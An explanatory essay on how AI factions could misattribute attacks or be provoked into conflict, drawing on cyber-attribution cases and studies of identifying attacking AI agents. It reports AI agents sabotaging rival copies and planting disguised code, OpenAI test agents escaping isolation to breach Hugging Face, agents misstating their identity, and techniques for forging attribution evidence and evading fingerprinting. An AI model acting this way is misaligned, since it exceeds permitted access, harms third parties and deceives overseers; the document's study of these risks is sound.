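# Misattribution and Catalytic Conflict Among AI Systems

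## How an AI system could blame the wrong attacker

Misattribution is a wrong judgement about who caused a harmful event, or a belief that somebody meant harm when nobody did. It matters most when the mistaken party can strike back. Catalytic conflict is a conflict between two parties that a third deliberately causes, for instance by staging an attack that one will blame on the other. Both problems are older than artificial intelligence. Cold War strategists worried that a third country might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear war.

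AI researchers study such problems because AI systems are starting to work among other AI systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that groups of AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, though such groups are still fairly rare. They define "conflict" broadly as any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could be made better for one party without making it worse for another. A war over a misunderstanding fits this definition because both sides would have been better off clearing up the misunderstanding.

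### One lost data centre, five possible causes

In a hypothetical case, three AI factions, A, B and C, compete for computing power but are at peace. An AI faction is one AI system, or a group of systems, that pursues its own goals and can act against others. The three share networks and the data centres they run on. One night A loses a data centre when the servers stop responding. In the surviving logs, A finds commands from an account that belongs to B's agents.

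At least five different events could lie behind this.

- B attacked. It wanted the capacity for itself, or feared A's growth, and ordered its agents to destroy the site.
- A had an accident. A faulty update shut down the cooling, and B's agents appear in the logs only because they were at work on the same network that night.
- B's agents did the damage, but B did not want it. They had an order to free up storage on shared machines and deleted files that A needed.
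- People attacked. A criminal group, a company or a government broke in, using an account that it had stolen from B.
- C attacked and made the attack look like B's.

The log entry and the loss are both compatible with all five, and A may have little other evidence for the first few hours.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) mentions automated border patrols that accidentally start firing on one another, and planning systems that falsely warn of an imminent attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may be good at disguising who is behind an attack, since an operator could tell an AI system to write attack scripts in the style of a known hacking group.

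### What A can get wrong

Attribution is the judgement of who caused a harmful event, on whose behalf and with what intent. An agent's principal is the person, organisation or AI system it acts for. A might prove that B's agents sent the commands and still not know whether B ordered them to or C had taken control of them.

Suppose that A settles on the obvious reading, that B attacked it. How wrong A is depends on what really happened.

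| What really happened | Is B the culprit? | Did anyone mean to harm A? |
|---|---|---|
| B attacked | Yes | Yes |
| A had an accident | No, there is no culprit | No |
| B's agents did damage that B did not want | B's agents are, but B gave no such order | No |
| People attacked | No | Yes |
| C attacked in B's name | No | Yes |

The table separates two errors, blaming the wrong culprit and inferring the wrong intent, and A can make either one alone. If people broke in, A is right that it was attacked but blames the wrong attacker. If B's agents blundered, A traces the damage to the right source but mistakes the blunder for aggression. In the accident, A makes both errors. A false alarm is an event that somebody mistakes for an attack, so the accident and the blunder are false alarms, while the break-in and C's attack are not.

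If A blames the wrong attacker, it punishes an innocent party and leaves the guilty one free to try again. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) connect attribution to deterrence, since an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. Launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics have meant that no state could expect to get away with a nuclear attack. Generous and colleagues fear that AI could bring weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, or disinformation that hides the perpetrator.

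Errors about intent call for a different remedy, as one experiment suggests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on tests in which agents built on the company's Claude models had to share a workspace. In one test, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers ran three copies of the same model on separate virtual machines and asked each to rewrite a shared Python program in a different language from the others, so one copy's progress hindered the rest. All the models that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

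These agents knew who was obstructing them but misjudged why, so better forensics would not have helped. Sometimes they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile aims, and then the escalation stopped. Three copies of one model in a shared codebase are very different from factions with data centres to lose, and the researchers had built the clash into the instructions. But SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic designed the test to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real deployments.

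### Honest mistakes and induced ones

A might wrongly blame B for a cooling failure because A was hasty or lacked evidence, which is an honest mistake. But if A blames B because C planted B's name in the logs, C's attack is a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work. The difference matters for what A should do next, because further investigation tends to correct an honest mistake but may turn up more planted evidence if C induced the mistake.

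C may use a false flag simply to escape punishment, as when it wants A's data centre gone and attacks it in B's name. C is a provocateur, the third party that tries to bring about a catalytic conflict, only if it wants A and B to fight. A provocateur can also work without a false flag, for example by feeding A invented warnings about B's plans. In practice the motives may be mixed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which a robotics company shoots down foreign spy drones and then attacks drone facilities abroad without permission. When its own government sends in law enforcement, the executives fear for their lives and freedom and secretly launch a cyberattack on that government, partly to distract it and partly to make it more willing to attack the foreign adversary.

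The government in the story traces the attack to the company and responds with military force. Robotics companies around the world see this as a terrifying precedent, and many end up in armed conflict with their own governments. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of this is. It illustrates how a provocation could fail, with the victim blaming the right party, and still lead to a war that nobody planned.

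Disguise can also arise without a plan to deceive. Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises a warning by the researchers Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese about AI agents that defend military networks. Such an agent might learn by itself that posing as the Red Cross makes an enemy abort an attack. In the example, A could therefore face a false flag that C never ordered. Similarly, the code in Anthropic's experiment may have been disguised to protect it from deletion, not to set two rivals against each other.

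### Why A may feel unable to wait

A could investigate before acting. The risk of waiting depends on what else A might lose in the meantime, and two ideas from the study of war help explain that risk.

Offence dominance means that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. Hammond and colleagues think AI could push in this direction, because if offensive cyber abilities grow faster than defensive ones, attacks on other AI systems could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. Data centres add to the problem because so much depends on them. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* raises the possibility that an attacker could do substantial harm by hitting data centres alone.

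A first-strike incentive is the advantage a party expects from attacking before it is attacked. Suppose A has four data centres left, an attacker can disable one every three days, and a proper inquiry takes two weeks. A would lose all four in twelve days, before the inquiry finished, and would have no means of acting on its findings. The *Survey* calls the resulting pressure a "use-them-or-lose-them" dynamic and expects it around military AI systems that are both powerful and vulnerable. Even if B is innocent, it may expect A to attack if it knows that A suspects it, and may therefore see an advantage in attacking first.

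A faction or a state might respond to this pressure by automating its retaliation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how this could start a war in another fictional story. Military leaders fear a surprise attack that would leave them no time to respond. They would prefer that every side automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back, so they let their systems retaliate instantly. One system malfunctions, detects an attack that never happened and strikes. The other side's systems retaliate, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

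It is unclear how far this applies to AI factions, because the numbers above are made up and nobody knows whether attack would be so much easier than defence. Software is also easy to copy, as Hammond and colleagues note, and a faction with working copies in many places has much less to fear from the next strike, so it could wait for the evidence. A faction would be under pressure to hit back at once mainly if it had concentrated what it values in a few places it cannot defend.

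### Why people have a stake

The suspects in the example include people, since one of the five causes is a human break-in. A could blame a company or a government for something that B did. It could also correctly identify a criminal group but wrongly conclude that the group was working for a state.

People are likely targets as well, because they own data centres, work in them and rely on the services that run there. If A attacks B's computers, it may well be attacking human property in some country's territory. The legal position is unsettled. Generous and colleagues ask how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if an army used their systems to fight.

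Bystanders could suffer even if both factions took care to avoid harming them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents as an emerging way to run infrastructure such as power grids and city services, and a fight on shared networks could reach these systems. The factions might not stop once the damage became serious by human standards. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton) considers the possibility that a conflict could harm people without harming the AI systems that wage it.

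Finally, the provocateur, C, could be a group of people rather than an AI system. A government that feared two powerful AI factions might want them to weaken each other, and so might a company that competed with their makers.

### What is hypothetical and what is not

No war between independent AI factions has taken place, and whether capable AI systems would fight at all is an open theoretical question. Clifton defines a costly conflict as one where all the parties would have preferred another available outcome, and asks why intelligent and rational parties would ever end up in one. AI Safety Book's *Conflict* gives two answers from bargaining theory. The parties may be unable to make a settlement that each can trust the other to keep, or they may lack the information to see what a conflict would cost. Misattribution is an information problem. A smarter A would make fewer honest mistakes,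 but it might also face a smarter C, so intelligence alone does not eliminate the problem.

Several parts of the example have real precedents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack the AI company Hugging Face. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that most current deployments let agents reuse a person's or software service's credentials, which can make it impossible to establish which agent in a chain did what. Hammond and colleagues recall that an automated American missile defence system mistakenly shot down a British plane in 2003, during the Iraq war, killing both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override the system and trusted it to be right.

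These cases still differ greatly from the example. Their agents worked for companies or armies and ran on machines that other people controlled. No AI system is known to own data centres and defend them for its own ends, and no public record shows one staging an attack to set two others against each other.

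## How cyberattacks are attributed, and how the evidence is faked

People who investigate hacking often start with evidence no better than the log entries that led A to suspect B. Their methods suggest what A could find out about the attack, and an impostor might be able to lead A into the same mistakes they have made.

### Machine, operator, principal and intent

To attribute a cyberattack, an investigator has to establish which machine carried it out, who operated the machine, which principal the operator worked for, and what that principal wanted. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, warns that answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the next, and illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco.

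The attack traffic reaches San Francisco from a computer in Arkansas. Its internet address reveals the service provider, and investigators can order the provider to name the subscriber, if it still has the logs. The subscriber is Karen, who is 84, and on her computer they might find malware that regularly contacts an address in Greece. They would then know two of the machines used in the attack, Karen's and the one in Greece that controlled it.

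Investigators need other evidence to find the operator. Hackers from China and Romania have used the Greek address before, and most of the hackers who have used this malware are Chinese. An American intelligence agency has infiltrated a private Chinese forum where, eight days before the attack, someone called George asked about security at the San Francisco site. No single clue is conclusive, since a thief could have used George's login, for example, but together the clues may make George the most likely operator.

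The party ultimately responsible for the attack is still unknown. George is a Chinese citizen who sat at a keyboard in Greece, and he belongs to a Russian crime group. Its head is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service, the FSB. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan told his friend over dinner that some activity at the San Francisco site was giving him trouble, though they did not talk about hacking. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. More forensic work on the computers would not settle which of them was responsible, and even a recording of the dinner might not show whether Ivan was asking for an attack or just complaining.

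If a navy ship fires a missile in peacetime, other countries by convention hold its government responsible unless the government can show that the captain acted alone, for instance by prosecuting him or opening its records. Lin finds it unclear how such conventions apply to hacking. This uncertainty matters more as the machines used in attacks become easier to trace. According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to trace the machines, but the people or states legally responsible remain hard to identify. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that some criminal hackers also take direction from the country that shelters them, and some are government hackers earning money on the side.

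Delegation complicates the question further. Lin describes leaders who state a general aim and leave subordinates to carry it out. A subordinate may then go too far in doing what he thinks the leader wants. An overzealous storage clean-up by B's agents would be an example.

### Why motive is harder to establish than method

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides an investigation into three levels. The tactical level covers how the attack worked technically. At the operational level, analysts reconstruct the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile, and develop competing explanations. At the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders decide who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond.

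Uncertainty tends to increase from the tactical to the strategic level. Logs and malware can show how an intruder got in but rarely why, so judgements about motive depend much more on assumptions. Rid and Buchanan therefore want investigators to report probabilities rather than a yes or no. They also want leaders to challenge the conclusions and, if the stakes are high enough, to have a separate team repeat the work.

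The kind of damage an attack causes is some evidence of intent. Saboteurs usually want to cause direct losses, while spies avoid them so that they can keep spying. But the result of an attack may differ from its purpose. A small power cut caused by hackers could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much worse, or an accident during reconnaissance. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that knowing the attacker's identity is not enough to deter attacks, since one operation can have several stages and purposes. Working out which purpose applies takes more time and knowledge.

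Prejudice can lead investigators to blame a state without enough evidence. In a hypothetical example from Rid and Buchanan, Saudi investigators who discover that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco might assume that Iran ordered it, even if the evidence did not fully support that. Similarly, if A already expects B to attack, it could assume that B ordered an attack carried out by B's agents.

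### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

Some evidence is copyable, meaning an impostor can produce it as easily as the party it points to. Edwards (2017) notes that people can copy, alter, create or delete digital records, unlike the traces of a nuclear or biological event, and that they can pass off an attack as an accident or incompetence. Copyable evidence should carry little weight under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

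Investigators widely use working hours and language as clues to an attacker's identity, although Rid and Buchanan consider both easy to fake. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese military hackers in 2014, they described servers that checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. In another case, Russian researchers suspected that native Spanish speakers had written a piece of malware because it contained Spanish slang and came from computers with Spanish settings. To fake such clues, an impostor mainly needs to change a clock or a language setting and learn some slang.

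Shared code is harder to fake, and so better evidence that two attacks have the same author, when the code is private. Attackers often reuse public tools, which anyone can download, so an overlap in public code proves little. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Duqu, another piece of malware, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. An impostor who wanted to fake that link would first have had to get Stuxnet's source code.

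Attackers also reuse infrastructure, the servers and addresses they work through, so investigators can link attacks that used the same server. An impostor can rent a server in the suspect's country fairly cheaply. Using a server the suspect controls is harder, because the impostor has to break into it.

Unlike other evidence, great skill is hard for an attacker to fake, so it rules out less capable suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed hard-to-get details of the Iranian centrifuges, as well as machines of the same type for testing. Rid and Buchanan think these requirements ruled out everyone except a few governments. A skilled attacker can still imitate a clumsy one, so clumsy work does not rule out skilled suspects.

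An impostor does not have to fake a motive if the suspect already has one. C could wait until A and B were quarrelling over computing power and then attack A in B's name. An implausible motive can expose an impostor, because the victim may ask what the apparent culprit had to gain.

Evidence from inside the suspect's own organisation is probably the hardest to fake. Lin mentions reports that the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures partly on the basis of monitoring tools it had already installed. In the Moonlight Maze investigation, which began after the discovery of a large intrusion in 1998, the Defense Department supplemented forensic data with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings. Rid and Buchanan report that these other sources made it possible to attribute the intrusion to the Russian government with reasonable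 certainty. To fool investigations like these, C would have to fake communications among B's leaders or send its commands through the machines that A was secretly watching.

But such evidence is also hard for an honest investigator to get. A would have to identify B as a likely enemy and break into B's systems before any attack occurred, and B might regard the break-in as an attack. A might also be unable to convince others without revealing its sources. Edwards recalls that experts doubted the Sony attribution until the FBI provided more evidence.

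Faking many consistent clues is harder than faking one. In 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a group of hackers it called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army. Its evidence included Shanghai internet addresses, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, the unit's location and recruitment, and victims in industries that China considered strategic. According to Lin, Mandiant acknowledged only one alternative, that a secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers had run the same campaign right outside the unit's gates.

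### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018 hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. The Olympic website reportedly went down, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters at the Games lost wireless internet. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* lists other victims, including the French IT company Atos and two ski resort hotels. The malware, which researchers called Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, spread from machine to machine and wiped files.

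Within weeks, researchers had found clues that pointed to four different culprits. Cisco Talos, a security research group, described them:

- The Lazarus Group, which researchers link to North Korea. The malware looked for a file with almost the same name as one from a bank attack by Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. It also wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as Bluenoroff's malware did.
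- APT3, a group of hackers that analysts connect with China. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 percent of its code with a tool that APT3 used to steal passwords.
- APT10, another group that analysts connect with China. One function for creating encryption keys had appeared only in APT10's malware, according to the security company Intezer Labs.
- Whoever made NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017. Olympic Destroyer spread in similar ways, and it contained unused pieces of a public hacking tool that NotPetya had also exploited.

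Another attacker could have copied much of this. Security researchers had already published the Bluenoroff file names and the wiping method, and APT3's password tool was a version of Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Cisco Talos concluded that the attacker had planted misleading evidence and that the available evidence was not enough to identify the attacker. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* also treated the mixture of unrelated code as a possible sign of a false flag.

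The Russian security company Kaspersky found a much more specific link to Lazarus. When Microsoft's standard tools build a Windows program, they usually insert a hidden block of data, called the Rich header, near the start of the file. It records which tools and versions produced the program and how many components came from each. The part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files had exactly the same Rich header as an older Bluenoroff program, which suggested that the same people had built both programs on the same setup.

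Kaspersky's two accounts of what happened next differ slightly. *The Olympic False Flag* says that the match and other similarities first led the researchers to suspect Lazarus, and that they reconsidered because the motive and some findings at the Korean site did not fit. The technical account says that the match, which they found on 13 February, seemed too good to be true from the beginning. Either way, the researchers compared the header with the program that contained it.

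1. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s. This was correct for the Bluenoroff program.
2. The Olympic Destroyer file referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
3. Its startup code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010.
4. When the researchers built an almost identical program with Visual Studio 2010, they got a completely different header.

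So somebody had copied the header from the Bluenoroff program. Kaspersky also found a version of the file-wiping program that someone had uploaded to a malware-scanning service from France on 9 February. Its header appeared genuine. If the timestamp is right, the attackers built this version at 10:42 that morning, after they had attacked the hotels at about 9:00 GMT. They had removed a 60-minute delay before the program shut a computer down. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

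A more careful forger could have built the program with the old toolset, and the header might then have passed Kaspersky's test. Exposing the forgery did not reveal who was responsible, or even strictly clear Lazarus, which could have planted a bad copy of its own header to look framed. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk, quoted by SBS, was certain about the forgery but did not know who had carried out the attack. Central Chronicle's *Deterrence With Imperfect Attribution* blames Russian hackers and says their use of North Korean internet addresses made the source unclear at first. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it.

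### Turla and the Iranian servers

Kaspersky's method works when a clue does not fit the program that contains it. It would not detect a forgery if an attacker used the suspect's real tools and servers. In October 2019 the British National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency revealed such a case. Turla, a group of hackers widely believed to be Russian, had acquired an Iranian group's tools and broken into the servers the Iranians used to control their malware. Turla used this access to spy on victims of its own. The agencies thought the Iranian hackers almost certainly did not know about the intrusion.

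An investigator who traced one of these intrusions could have found real Iranian malware and a server that belonged to the Iranian group, and still have been wrong about who was operating them. A would make the same mistake if C had taken over B's account and A concluded that B was using it.

Turla may not have wanted to frame Iran, since other hackers' access is also useful for spying. In 2014, researchers exposed an operation that they connected with Turla. Rid and Buchanan note that its code contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests an interest in political intelligence. But a provocateur could also use other hackers' access to start a conflict.

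This kind of disguise takes a lot of effort because the attacker has to hack another group of hackers first. The attacker can also leave traces on the servers it takes over, so in the example, the best evidence of C's involvement might be on B's machines. Lin points out that an organisation that monitors its own network traffic may be able to show that an attack did not really come from it. B could clear itself this way, but only if A believed that B had not altered the records.

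### Could AI do the investigating?

Investigators already use software for part of attribution, since they cannot compare new malware with thousands of older samples by hand. Lin describes an American military research programme called Enhanced Attribution that recognises intruders by, among other things, their typing rhythm. This requires a database of known people. Without one, investigators can learn that the same person carried out two attacks but not who that person is.

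Language models could automate more of attribution by reading code, logs and old reports much faster than a human analyst. Rid and Buchanan argued that no technical procedure could fully automate attribution, because it depends on experience, good organisation and often a vague sense that something is wrong. They wrote years before today's language models, so the argument from experience may not hold.

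A system that only looked for the closest match among known groups could easily have blamed Lazarus for Olympic Destroyer, because its header perfectly matched one from Lazarus's malware. Kaspersky's researchers discovered the forgery by checking by hand whether each feature fitted the rest of the program. A language model might be able to make the same check, but a forger could use a similar model to test the malware before releasing it and fix any mismatches it found.

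### Does anonymity defeat deterrence?

If attackers can hide, the threat of punishment may not stop them. Suppose B would gain 50 from attacking A, and A's retaliation would do B 100 in harm. If B is certain that A will identify it, B expects to lose more than it gains. If B thinks A has only a 30% chance of identifying it, the expected harm falls to 30 and the attack becomes worthwhile. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a more complicated version, in which a victim has several possible attackers and only unreliable evidence about which one attacked.

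The political scientist Jon Lindsay replied to the pessimists in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), arguing that attribution gets easier as attacks get larger. A major attack on a valuable target takes more preparation and leaves more evidence, and the victim has more reason to spend heavily on finding the culprit. Many small attacks go unpunished partly because a thorough investigation would cost more than it was worth.

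Rid and Buchanan also expect the effort put into an investigation to depend on the damage done. They argue that defenders have the advantage in attribution, because a single mistake may be enough to identify the attacker. They therefore question the common view that the internet favours attackers, who have to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff observes that states have got better at attribution and have attributed much of the significant activity. According to Lin, deterrence is possible because attackers are uncertain whether they can stay hidden.

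A victim can also discourage attacks without knowing who might carry them out. Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, lists four ways to discourage attacks: punishment, good defences, shared interests that would make an attack harm the attacker too, and norms against attacking. Attribution problems do not strongly hinder the last three. However, Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) judges that strategies based mainly on defence and resilience are proving inadequate.

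The successful investigations may make attribution look more reliable than it is. Nobody knows how many false flags have worked, because when one works, people keep blaming the wrong party. Rid and Buchanan also relied mostly on reports that companies had published, and companies have little reason to publish failed investigations.

Sometimes a victim can deter an attacker without identifying it. An attacker that wants to force a concession has to make a demand, and the demand reveals something the attacker values and the victim could threaten. This does not help A much against a provocateur. C wants A to fight B, so it has no reason to make demands of its own, and it could issue false ones in B's name.

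Lindsay's argument is strongest against an attacker that wants to avoid punishment altogether, because it must stay hidden for as long as anyone keeps looking. A provocateur needs its disguise to last only until A attacks B. Rid and Buchanan themselves warn that political events may move faster than an investigation and that a sophisticated attacker will prolong one. A large attack would give A the best reason to investigate carefully, but it could also make A feel it had to respond before finishing the investigation.

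## Why an AI attacker is hard to identify

The Olympic Destroyer investigators were looking for people. If the intruder is an AI agent, investigators also have to work out what software it was, who set it running, and whether anyone intended what it did. They may have excellent evidence on one of these questions and none on the others.

### The parties behind an agent

At least five things could count as the identity of an AI attacker.

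- The model is the trained network, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights.
- A running copy is one instance of the model at work, with its own instructions and its own memory of the task. A model can run in thousands of copies at once.
- The developer trained the model.
- The deployer set up the agent. It chose the model and also the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands.
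- The principal, as before, is whoever the agent acts for.

Suppose A establishes that the agent in its logs ran on a model that B developed. B may sell access to the model to thousands of customers. One of them, a software company, could have deployed the agent for a client that B has never heard of. A would then know the model and its developer, but not who deployed the agent or for whom.

A could not infer much about the model from knowing the principal either. A deployer can replace one model with another without changing the rest of the agent, so two attacks for the same principal may look like the work of different attackers.

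*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar chain from the developer through the operator and the user to the agent and its tools. If an agent does harm after thirty steps of reasoning and a dozen tool calls, no single link is obviously responsible, and an attacker can design an attack to spread responsibility as widely as possible. Interaction between agents makes this worse. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), responsibility becomes diffuse when agents trigger one another's behaviour, and today's agents lack the verifiable identities that accountability would require.

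### Rented, open and stolen models

How much A learns from the model's name depends on who else can run it.

Many agents run on rented models, which stay on the vendor's computers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) defines agent attribution as using something an agent did to find the operator responsible for deploying it. The operator may control the agent's code, prompts and tools, but the agent's calls to a rented model pass through the vendor, which records them against an account. The vendor could therefore warn or suspend the operator, and the authorities could obtain the account details through the courts.

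This only helps if the vendor cooperates. If B is the vendor, A has to ask its main suspect to search its own records and report honestly what it finds. Even then, the records only lead to an account, which somebody may have stolen or opened under a false name.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so there may be no vendor with records. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks reported in July 2026. The company's researchers identified the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. The attacker spoke Chinese, but it would be a mistake to infer that from the use of a Chinese model, since people all over the world use DeepSeek.

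Stolen weights could mislead A more than open weights. A thief who copied B's weights could run the model on its own machines, and B would have no record of it. If everyone believed that only B had the model, signs of it in A's logs would look like proof that B was involved. The link between Stuxnet and Duqu rested on the same reasoning, which fails once someone else has a stolen copy.

A might identify all five and still not know whether anyone intended the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* lists several ways an operator could cause damage by accident, such as giving an agent too broad an objective, faulty stopping conditions or badly configured tools.

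### How well investigators can recognise a model

A victim normally sees only the requests and commands that reach its systems. It can't question the attacking agent or read its reasoning. Pasquini and colleagues tested how much a prepared defender can learn from this position.

They built honeypots, which are fake services that look worth attacking. One appeared to hold access keys for electrical substations. To get the keys, an agent had to state which model it ran on and then write several short documents, such as a log entry about a planned change. The method's name comes from a biblical story in which the pronunciation of "shibboleth" gave away where a speaker came from.

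The researchers had 15 models attack these honeypots, using several harnesses and seven kinds of task, and identified the models as follows.

1. They took the first plausible model name that the agent gave, ignoring names that agents often borrow from other models.
2. If there was no such name, they looked at what the agent had written. They counted short sequences of letters in the text and compared the result with samples from each of the 15 models.
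3. They chose the model whose samples were most similar.

The name alone identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the honeypot. Writing style alone did so in only 45% to 54% of runs, though random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. On the two honeypots that collected both, the combined method was right in 90% to 92% of runs. It did about as well on a harness or a kind of task that the researchers had left out of the writing samples.

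A separate honeypot identified the harness in 92% of runs from technical behavior, such as how long the harness waited before timing out on a slow command. It had to distinguish between only four harnesses, and one of them ran with a single model.

In about a third of the runs, the agent gave at least one false name although nobody had told it to, usually the name of an older, well-known model. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name of the same retired version of Anthropic's Claude at least once. In one run, an agent built on Grok 4.6 identified itself in 69 different ways and gave its real name once. Someone who found a single model name in a log could easily blame a company that had nothing to do with the attack, even if no third party had planned a deception.

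The researchers also told six models to conceal their identity and gave them a false name, which the models used in 92% of runs. The stated name was correct in 8% of runs, down from 95%, while the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Pasquini and colleagues therefore suggest believing a stated name only if it belongs to a model whose writing they have on file, and otherwise relying on style. With this rule, accuracy recovered to 79%.

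The rule works against an attacker that wants to hide, but it may not work against one that wants to frame somebody. All three false names in the test belonged to models that the researchers had no samples from, so the rule correctly rejected them. If C told its agent to give the name of B's model, and A had samples from that model, the rule would accept the false name. The instruction also covered only the agent's name, so the test does not show how well an agent could imitate another model's style.

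Most victims will have only ordinary traffic to examine, which reveals less about intruders than a honeypot that makes them write essays. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to tell 14 models apart by their clicks, scrolling and timing as the models looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. On a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, the easiest model to recognise scored 96% on one set of tasks and the hardest scored 45% on another, all within a single harness. When the researchers trained their program on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than chance, though training on both brought the average back to between 74% and 81%.

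Random delays between an agent's actions also made it harder to recognise, until the researchers retrained the program on delayed sessions. This suggests that defenders can learn to recognise an agent behind a simple disguise if they have examples of that disguise, but the victim of a first attack probably wouldn't have any.

Models that the investigator has never seen are a bigger problem for attribution. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and tested whether the program flagged that model's sessions as unfamiliar. It usually did better than chance, but often not by much. Seed 2.0 Lite, the model that had scored 96%, was among the hardest to flag. On three of the four sets of tasks, the program tended to rate Seed 2.0 Lite's sessions as more familiar than those of the models that had been included, so it could name the wrong model with high confidence.

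An agent's conversations reveal much more about which model it runs on than its clicks do. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports identifying a model's family and size correctly 98% of the time. But an agent breaking into a data centre has little reason to talk to the data centre's owner.

Other researchers have studied deliberate impersonation. *AgentTrace* (2026) considers agents built on open-weight models such as Llama 3 that pose as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The investigator gives an agent awkward copying tasks and examines how it repairs the resulting errors, but a victim usually can't give the attacking agent instructions. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider could cheat its customers by retraining a cheap model to pass as an expensive one in such tests. C could use the same technique to imitate B's model. *Are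 Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) finds four weaknesses common among methods for recognising models and describes attacks that exploit them.

Imitation may not be worth the effort, however. If B sells access to its model, C can rent it. A would then identify the model correctly, but the evidence would be as misleading as the real Iranian tools that Turla used.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

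In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, had to investigate an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they were. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system had broken into some of the company's internal systems and stolen credentials. The attacking system had carried out many thousands of actions through a swarm of short-lived environments, and it seemed to use a harness made for security research.

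Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. It said the attacker could have been a hosted model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. It reported the intrusion to the police and named no suspect.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. But the agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages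 on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

| | What Hugging Face could say on 16 July | What investigators later established |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Running copies | A swarm | About 700 agents |
| Developer | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Deployer | Unknown, but probably using a security-research harness | OpenAI |
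| Principal | Unknown | OpenAI, which had ordered a test and no attack |

Recognising the models might not have helped Hugging Face much. Nobody outside OpenAI could have had samples of the research model, so a program like that of Lugoloobi and colleagues might have misidentified it as a familiar one. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 to the public, so if Hugging Face had recognised that model, the natural conclusion would have been that a customer had got round its restrictions.

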